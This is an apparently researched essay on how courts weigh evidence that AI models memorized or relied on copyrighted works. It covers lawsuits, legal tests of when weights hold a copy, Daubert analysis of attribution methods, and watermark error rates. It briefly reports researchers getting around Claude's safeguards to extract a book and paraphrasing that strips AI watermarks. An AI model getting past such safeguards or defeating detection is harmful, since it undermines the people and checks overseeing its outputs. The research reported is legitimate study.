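If ChatGPT compared a model's output with a page of a book and graded the overlap, a person can repeat some of the comparisons and count its mistakes. This check is necessary because, in the studies of citations, models used as graders varied widely in how closely their grades matched those of human reviewers. If ChatGPT was instead asked whether another model had memorized a book, its answer is very weak evidence, because it can't inspect the other model's weights.

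The expert's opinion on style needs different evidence from his opinion on memorization. A model can pick up an author's style from imitators, reviews and short excerpts, so a good imitation doesn't show that the model trained on a particular book, let alone that it can reproduce that book.

Judge Breyer will hear the motions to exclude both witnesses and both sides' motions for summary judgment by video on December 18, 2026. He moved the hearing from October 30, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026). Few judges have had to weigh evidence of this kind. According to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, only three AI copyright lawsuits had reached summary judgment before this one, not counting a case about a legal search engine that is now on appeal.

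### Books, lyrics and images in other cases

Two of those three lawsuits ended in rulings in June 2025. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, thirteen authors sued Meta over books it had used to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta. He discussed at length how AI might harm the market for books, but wrote that courts can't decide cases on "general understandings" and need evidence from the parties. According to the evidence on memorization, even prompts designed to extract text could not get more than about 50 words of the plaintiffs' books out of Llama.

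This is consistent with researchers extracting nearly all of *Harry Potter* from a Llama model, because the same researchers got almost nothing from the novel by Richard Kadrey, the first plaintiff. Showing the judge only the *Harry Potter* result would have misled him about the books in dispute.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup took for granted the authors' claim that each trained model kept compressed copies of their books. He still held that the training was fair use, so nobody had to prove what the model had memorized.

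In the third lawsuit, music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics. Their 2023 complaint includes outputs from Anthropic's model Claude. In one example, Claude responded to a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly with lyrics from Don McLean's "American Pie", although the prompt mentioned neither McLean nor the title. This is stronger evidence than a response to a prompt that quotes the lyrics, because the words can't have come from the prompt. It doesn't show where Claude learned them, since many websites reproduce popular lyrics.

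The publishers also wanted Claude's chat records, and the two sides argued over how many would be enough to measure a rare event. A magistrate judge settled on five million. If lyrics were as rare as OpenAI says news text is, that sample would contain about six cases, too few for a precise estimate. She also struck a paragraph about the sample size from the declaration of Anthropic's data scientist. The paragraph cited a real article with the wrong title and authors because Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format the citation. A summary judgment hearing was scheduled for June 10, 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Breyer grants request to amend scheduling order* (2026).

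Courts in Germany and England have also ruled on whether a model itself contains a copy of the work it was trained on. GEMA, the German society that manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The two sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data, and simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce them. The court compared the outputs with the originals and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that the models contained copies of the lyrics and that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for the outputs. The judgment was open to appeal.

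A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite result for images in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. It still argued that the image model Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy. The judge rejected this argument because the evidence on how the model works showed that its weights did not store Getty's pictures.

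Getty won part of its trade mark claim because some early versions of the model had produced pictures with Getty watermarks. A watermark in an output works somewhat like an accidental canary. It is good evidence that the model trained on pictures carrying that mark, but it doesn't show which ones.

The courts in Munich and London applied different statutes and received different proof. GEMA could show near-exact copies of the lyrics next to the originals. Getty had no comparable set of reproduced photographs for this claim, so the judge had to rely on an account of how such models generally work.

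### When a model is itself a copy

US courts have not yet decided whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work, according to Lemley and Cooper. Some plaintiffs have argued instead that every model is a derivative work (an adaptation) of everything it trained on, but judges have mostly rejected this. The newsletter *The rare bug is an existential threat* quotes Judge Chhabria as saying that the argument would require someone to put the Llama model next to Sarah Silverman's book and find the two similar.

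The US Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can reproduce it, including with the help of a machine. A DVD fits this definition even though people need a player to watch it. A model fits less easily because its weights store statistical relationships rather than a file, and the same prompt may produce the work on one attempt and something else on the next.

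Lemley and Cooper expect courts to deal with this by taking a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law but an unsatisfying policy, and suggest changing the statute. Lemley formerly represented defendants, including Meta and Anthropic, in several AI copyright cases, but had no clients as of July 2026.

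Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, support a broader test. They distinguish extraction, where a user deliberately gets the model to generate a near-exact copy, from reconstruction, where someone obtains the copy from the model by any means. In their view, a model has memorized a text if someone can reconstruct a substantial part of it, and the model then contains a copy under the statute. That copy exists from the moment of training, even if no user ever prompts for it. Cooper also co-wrote the 2026 paper, whose test differs partly because that paper predicts what courts will do.

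The choice of test could change the result for a real book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized more than five times as much of *The Da Vinci Code* as anyone could realistically extract. A court that asks about practical extraction would consider the smaller amount, while one that accepts any means of reconstruction might consider an amount closer to the larger. The second court would need to know whether anyone could recover those passages without already having the book.

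A test based on how easily a model reproduces a work must also specify whether safeguards count, such as those that researchers had to get around before Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced *Harry Potter*. If a court counts them, adding a filter to the chatbot could lead it to find that the model no longer holds a copy, even though the model's weights haven't changed. If the court ignores them, the ordinary user's experience becomes irrelevant. An expert should therefore report results both with and without the safeguards.

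### Presuming that a work was used

In all these cases the developer holds the best evidence. Some legislators want to shift the burden of proof, so that a court would presume that a developer used a work unless the developer shows otherwise. The proposals differ in what triggers the presumption:

- In the US, Senator Peter Welch introduced the TRAIN Act in 2024 and again in July 2025. It would let copyright owners who believe in good faith that a developer used their work demand its training records by subpoena. If the developer didn't comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work.
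- In France, a group of senators introduced a bill in December 2025 that would presume use as soon as some indication makes it plausible. The indication could come from how the developer built or deployed the system, or from an output.
- In the European Parliament, a 2025 draft report by Axel Voss proposed a presumption against developers that fail to meet their transparency duties. Reports of this kind are recommendations and don't change the law.

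The American version, the TRAIN Act, resembles a sanction that judges can already impose for misconduct. The second sanction that the publishers want against OpenAI would have the court assume what the missing logs contained. The TRAIN Act would create a similar presumption about training records, but the copyright owner would not have to sue first or prove that the developer had destroyed anything. A developer could avoid the presumption by handing over its records.

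The French version is more open to objection, because it depends on how much evidence counts as an indication. The chatbot's "14 of 60" might make it plausible that the developer trained on the newspaper's article, but the figure could just as well have come from the city's own report or from one of thirty copies. Each of those publishers could invoke the presumption on the same evidence. A long, distinctive passage would be a much safer basis for the presumption than a shared fact.

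Developers can also object that they would have to prove a negative. A developer with a complete archive and a search tool such as OLMoTrace can do this for exact text. Paraphrases are harder to rule out, and a developer that didn't keep its data, or built on another company's open-weight model, may be unable to rule out either. A small company would then lose cases because of poor records, even if it had copied nothing. Supporters can answer that the developer, not the newspaper, chose what to keep.

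Even a presumption that nobody rebuts would establish only that the developer used the article, not that the article shaped the answer.

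## Applying the rules for expert evidence to each method

To prove in a US federal court that its article shaped the chatbot's answer, the newspaper needs an expert opinion that satisfies Rule 702. The judge rules on the specific opinion the expert offers, so its wording can matter as much as her choice of method.

### Narrow and broad opinions

Suppose the expert deletes the article from the prompt, and the probability of the answer "14 of 60" falls from 88% to 38%. She can report only that measurement, which is a narrow opinion that the other side can check by repeating the test. To give the broader opinion that the article caused the answer, she also has to show that her prompt matches the original and that the drop did not come from the gap left by the deletion.

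The difference is larger for training data. "This book caused this paragraph" is a broader opinion than "the model reproduced 200 consecutive words of this book", because the model could have learned the content from a copy, a review or a summary. The broader opinion also implies a comparison with a model trained without the book, which usually doesn't exist.

A judge can admit the narrow opinion and exclude the broad one. An article in the May 2026 papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules quotes the Supreme Court's reason for excluding such opinions: "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

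### Five methods under the Daubert factors

The table applies the five factors to one opinion for each method. The ratings are the author's assessment, not a court's.

| Method and opinion | Testable | Peer review | Error rate | Standards | General acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Context ablation:** "Removing this page lowered the answer's probability from x to y" | Yes, by repeating the runs | Yes | Measurable on the disputed answer, with unrelated pages as controls | None | Yes, if the prompt still makes sense after the removal |
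| **Model-written citation:** "The model relied on the page it linked" | Yes, by changing the page | Yes, but the findings count against it | Unknown for the disputed model, and poor in some tests | None | No |
| **Text matching:** "This passage is in the training data" | Yes, by looking it up | Yes | Close to zero for exact matches | Few needed for an exact match | Yes for presence, no for cause |
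| **Extraction:** "The model trained on a text containing this passage" | Yes, with newer passages as controls | Yes | Measurable, and low for long passages | Partial: researchers usually require 50 tokens | Yes for long, unusual passages |
| **Influence functions:** "Deleting this document would have lowered the answer's probability" | Yes on small models, but rarely affordable on large ones | Yes | Unknown for large models, and often high on small ones | None | For debugging, but not for proving what deletion would do |

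Context ablation does well because the expert measures the disputed answer itself. Its weak point is the lack of standards, since no professional body has specified what should replace a deleted page or how large a drop is meaningful. The expert should decide both before the first run.

An ablation expert also has to keep her records. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft's Copilot but couldn't recall his prompt or name Copilot's sources. The New York court entered the same prompt into Copilot repeatedly and got a different value each time. It found no evidence that Copilot was reliable. An ablation expert who has saved the full prompt, the model version and every log-probability can answer the questions that the expert in *Weber* could not.

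When a model writes its own citation, no expert has applied a method. The newspaper can still use the link to prove that the chatbot displayed it on a certain date, but this doesn't prove that the chatbot relied on the linked source.

Text matching requires almost no inference. The parties are more likely to dispute whether the developer handed over all its training data than whether a passage is in the data. Extraction requires an inference from what the model can reproduce to what it trained on, but the expert can measure how often that inference fails.

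The closest precedent for influence functions is *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a patent case in Delaware. The court excluded the testimony of the defendant's damages expert, who had relied on two commercial tools that score patents. He couldn't explain how one tool calculated its scores. He understood the other, but gave equal weight to each of its inputs, including the number of inventors, without connecting them to a patent's value.

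An expert on influence functions can explain every step of the formula, so she avoids the first problem. The second is harder to avoid because she has to justify her damping term λ, the layers she included and the loss she measured. She must also show that these choices help predict what deleting the article would do.

Explaining a system and testing it are separate ways to show that it is reliable. Another article in the committee's papers argues that good independent tests can make up for the lack of a full explanation. It cites the AI textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather trust an untried aircraft with a detailed safety explanation or one that has completed 100 flights. Influence functions applied to a large model resemble the untried aircraft, because the mathematics is clear but hardly anyone has checked the predictions by retraining at that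 scale.

### What zero errors in 300 tests means

If a method flags none of 300 decoys, its true false-positive rate could still be about 1%. The same limit can be worked out for any number of tests. If the rate is p, the chance of no false positives in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The same reasoning gives limits for other results:

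| Relevant tests | False positives | Upper limit for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

These limits apply to the disputed case only if the tests resemble it:

- **The same model.** The expert should test the disputed version, or show that the one she tested behaves alike.
- **The same kind of claim.** Tests of whether a method finds supporting text don't show how often it is wrong about causes.
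- **The same data conditions.** Decoys for a widely copied article need near-copies too.

Suppose 200 of the 300 tests used a smaller model and another 60 used documents without copies. Then only 40 tests are relevant, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 7%. If those 40 tests consist of four prompts for each of ten articles, the results may not be independent. In the worst case, they provide only as much information as ten independent tests, and the limit rises to 26%.

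The probability that the newspaper is right depends on the other evidence, even when the method's false-positive rate is well measured. Suppose a method flags a true source 50% of the time and an irrelevant document 1% of the time. A flag then multiplies the odds that the document is the source by 50. This raises the probability from 50% to 98% if the other evidence made the newspaper's article as likely as not to be the source, but only from 0.1% to about 5% if the article was one of 1,000 equally likely candidates. Treating the 1% as the chance that a flagged document is not the source is called the prosecutor's fallacy.

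### General validity and valid application

Courts that admit a method before anyone has measured its errors risk convicting innocent people. Forensic examiners testified about fingerprints, bite marks and hair for decades without adequate validation, as a 2009 report by the US National Research Council documented, and some of the people convicted on such evidence were innocent.

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed a stricter approach in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. It separated two questions:

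- **Foundational validity** means that studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate for its intended use, with measured error rates.
- **Validity as applied** means that the examiner can use the method competently, did so in the case at hand, and did not overstate the result.

Foundational validity corresponds to Rule 702's requirement of reliable methods, and validity as applied corresponds to its requirement that those methods be applied reliably. PCAST rejected bite-mark comparison but accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid. It wanted juries to know, however, that the false-positive rate for fingerprint comparison could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another.

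PCAST approved software that analyses mixed DNA samples, such as TrueAllele, only under the conditions that studies had covered. These were mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. A court could limit extraction evidence in the same way, for example to passages of at least 50 tokens, with comparable newer passages as controls.

An expert can meet one requirement and fail the other. If she runs an extraction test but accidentally includes the passage in her prompt, she has misapplied a valid method. An expert who computes influence scores on a commercial model without error has still used a method that nobody has validated for such models. PCAST also wanted examiners to prove their competence on samples with known answers. Attribution experts can do this with planted facts and decoys.

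Courts don't have to follow PCAST, and the US Justice Department disputes its view of which studies can establish validity. Its distinction still helps a judge, because an article on influence functions in a leading journal can support only the first requirement.

### How AI watermarks fared

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer makes a model leave in its text, so that a detector can later identify the text as AI-generated. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) tests three watermarks against the Daubert factors. Watermarks identify the model that wrote a text, not the sources that shaped it, so they are not an attribution method in the sense used here. But they raise the same problem of error rates.

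Two of the methods, KGW and Unigram, divide a model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and make the model favour green ones. The detector counts the green tokens. With g green tokens among n, and a share γ of the vocabulary green, it computes

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

and reports a watermark if z is above 4. The third method, SynthID-Text, uses a more complex score. Google uses SynthID in its own products, but Tamim and Khan tested an open-source version.

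For each method, the study generated 30 watermarked texts, had another model paraphrase them, and kept only the paraphrases close in meaning to the originals.

| Method | Watermarked texts missed | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged | Detected watermarks lost after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 21 of 30 (70%) | 0 of 237 | 100 of 100 |
| Unigram | 25 of 30 (83%) | 0 of 237 | 41 of 41 |
| SynthID-Text | 24 of 30 (80%) | 10 of 184 (5.4%) | 58 of 59 |

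All three methods fully met two of the five Daubert factors, testability and peer review. They failed on error rates and standards, and partly met the fifth, acceptance among researchers.

Tamim and Khan also scored each method from 0 to 5 on twelve criteria and required it to pass three minimum checks. Unigram passed the checks and scored 40 of 60 points, exactly enough for the verdict "conditionally forensic ready", even though it had missed 83% of watermarked texts. Its points for documentation and peer review made up for its poor detection. They present this as a limit of scorecards. It is also a reason not to add up the ratings of the five attribution methods, since peer review can't compensate for an unknown error rate.

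The experiment probably understates how well watermarks work on longer texts, because its texts were only 50 tokens long. If half the vocabulary is green, a z above 4 requires at least 40 green tokens out of 50 (80%), but only 129 out of 200 (65%). The paraphrasing results also come from few original texts; the 41 Unigram paraphrases, for example, were versions of at most five.

The high miss rate also matters less if a party relies on a positive result. Unigram flagged 17% of watermarked texts and none of the 237 unmarked ones, and Tamim and Khan put the upper limit on its false positive rate at 1.6%. (They use a two-sided interval; the formula above gives 1.3%.) A positive result is therefore at least ten times as likely for a watermarked text as for an unmarked one, if the unmarked texts tested resemble the disputed text. A negative result is almost no evidence that a text is unmarked,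 because the detector misses most watermarks.

Their stronger objection is that error rates vary with conditions. They cite a larger study in which, after the same attack, KGW detected 85.8% of watermarked texts from one model and 33.4% from another. An expert who quoted the first figure in a case about the second model would be giving the court a known error rate that doesn't apply to that model.

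### The proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses who testify as experts. It doesn't clearly cover AI output that a party submits without calling an expert. A proposed Rule 707 was meant to cover such evidence. The Judicial Conference of the United States published the first version for comment in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025). That version applied to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. The evidence had to meet Rule 702's four requirements if it would have fallen under that rule coming from a witness. The output of simple scientific instruments was exempt.

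Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, describes what happened next. The committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The main objections were:

- **It was too broad.** The law firm Proskauer reports that a lawyers' association feared for routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage.
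- **It was too early.** The Justice Department considered the problem hypothetical. Federal public defenders replied that prosecutors were already using such evidence.
- **It might backfire.** WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that the wording would let in more unreliable testimony. Other critics worried that it gave parties a way to avoid calling an expert.
- **It would cost too much.** Parties with little money might be unable to pay for the technical experts they would need.

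On May 7, 2026, the committee agreed on a new draft to study further. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

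The draft's explanatory note would help a judge assess attribution even when an expert testifies. It suggests asking whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to those of the case, whether the other side can reproduce the output, and whether anyone independent of the developer has tested the system. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output, unless validation studies show a low error rate.

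It is less clear which attribution tools the new draft would cover. The draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. That probably includes a tool that computes influence scores, since these predict the effect of deleting a document, but probably not a program that looks up an exact passage.

The advisory committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment yet. According to Proskauer, the Standing Committee, which oversees the advisory committee, then decided in early June not to recommend action and sent the rule back for further study. Furman had submitted it to that meeting only for information, so the June decision confirmed the advisory committee's earlier decision to pause.

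The next step was a meeting with technical experts and lawyers in Boston on October 15, 2026. In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, Brinsa (2026) describes its opening panel on deepfakes. A policy lawyer from OpenAI told the committee that she did not expect any scientific method to become reliable at detecting AI images. She added that every company runs its own watermarking system and that none will ever be completely reliable.

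The meeting appears to have produced no decision to adopt or republish Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI rules project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

### Attribution evidence without an expert

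Until the rules change, a party could try to avoid Rule 702. Suppose a newspaper employee asks the chatbot whether it learned "14 of 60" from the newspaper, and it says yes. She could try to repeat that answer in court. She could also run a commercial attribution tool without knowing how it works, then submit a printout showing a score of 87% for the article.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (article abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). He proposes treating AI statements as hearsay. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them outside court, but it has many exceptions for statements that are likely to be reliable.

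The advisory committee considers the hearsay rules a poor fit for AI output. The usual remedy for hearsay is to question the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. That could be a good reason to exclude the system's statement, but the hearsay exceptions developed around human motives and memory, so judges would need new reasons to trust a chatbot's answer or an attribution score.

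Judges can already apply Rule 901, which lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system produces accurate results, though Furman notes that this requires less proof than Rule 702 does. The Justice Department argues that judges can also insist on an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. Neither rule guarantees that a judge will ask for an error rate.

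The other side should therefore object before trial and ask the judge to hold the printout to Rule 702's standards. A party with good attribution evidence should call an expert anyway, because a judge may exclude the printout if nobody can explain why a copy of the article scored lower.

### Whether to admit imperfect attribution

The strongest case for admitting an imperfect attribution method begins with Rule 702, which requires reliability, not certainty. Courts admit fingerprint comparisons despite their known errors. In a civil case, the newspaper only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, and a score that is right somewhat more often than chance can help show that. The developer can cross-examine the newspaper's expert, call its own, and tell the jury how often the method fails. The jury can then give the score little weight.

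Supporters can add that the newspaper may have no better proof. If a judge excludes the newspaper's estimate because it lacks a full retraining test, the developer benefits from having prevented the newspaper from running that test.

Jurors can't decide how much weight to give a score without knowing how often the method is wrong. They could discount a score from a method with a 10% false-positive rate, but they would have to guess how much to discount it if the rate were unknown. A precise number from a complicated program may also persuade them more than it should. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 responded to judges who left such defects to the jury.

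Cross-examination also works only if the other side can find the mistakes. A developer with the model and a team of researchers can rerun the newspaper's analysis. But if the developer offers the score as evidence, the newspaper may be unable to check whether a different λ would have put its article at the top. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* raises a related question about Rule 707, which is whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

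The lack of better proof is a serious problem, but it doesn't make a weak method more accurate. A judge can address the problem more directly by ordering the developer to provide access or run a removal test, and by penalizing a developer that destroyed the necessary records. If a full test is impossible, the judge can still admit the narrow opinions. A jury can understand that removing a page lowered a probability from 88% to 38%, or that a model reproduced a passage but none of 300 comparable newer passages. An influence score for a large commercial model doesn't yet have similar support, so it is better used to choose which documents to remove in the test.
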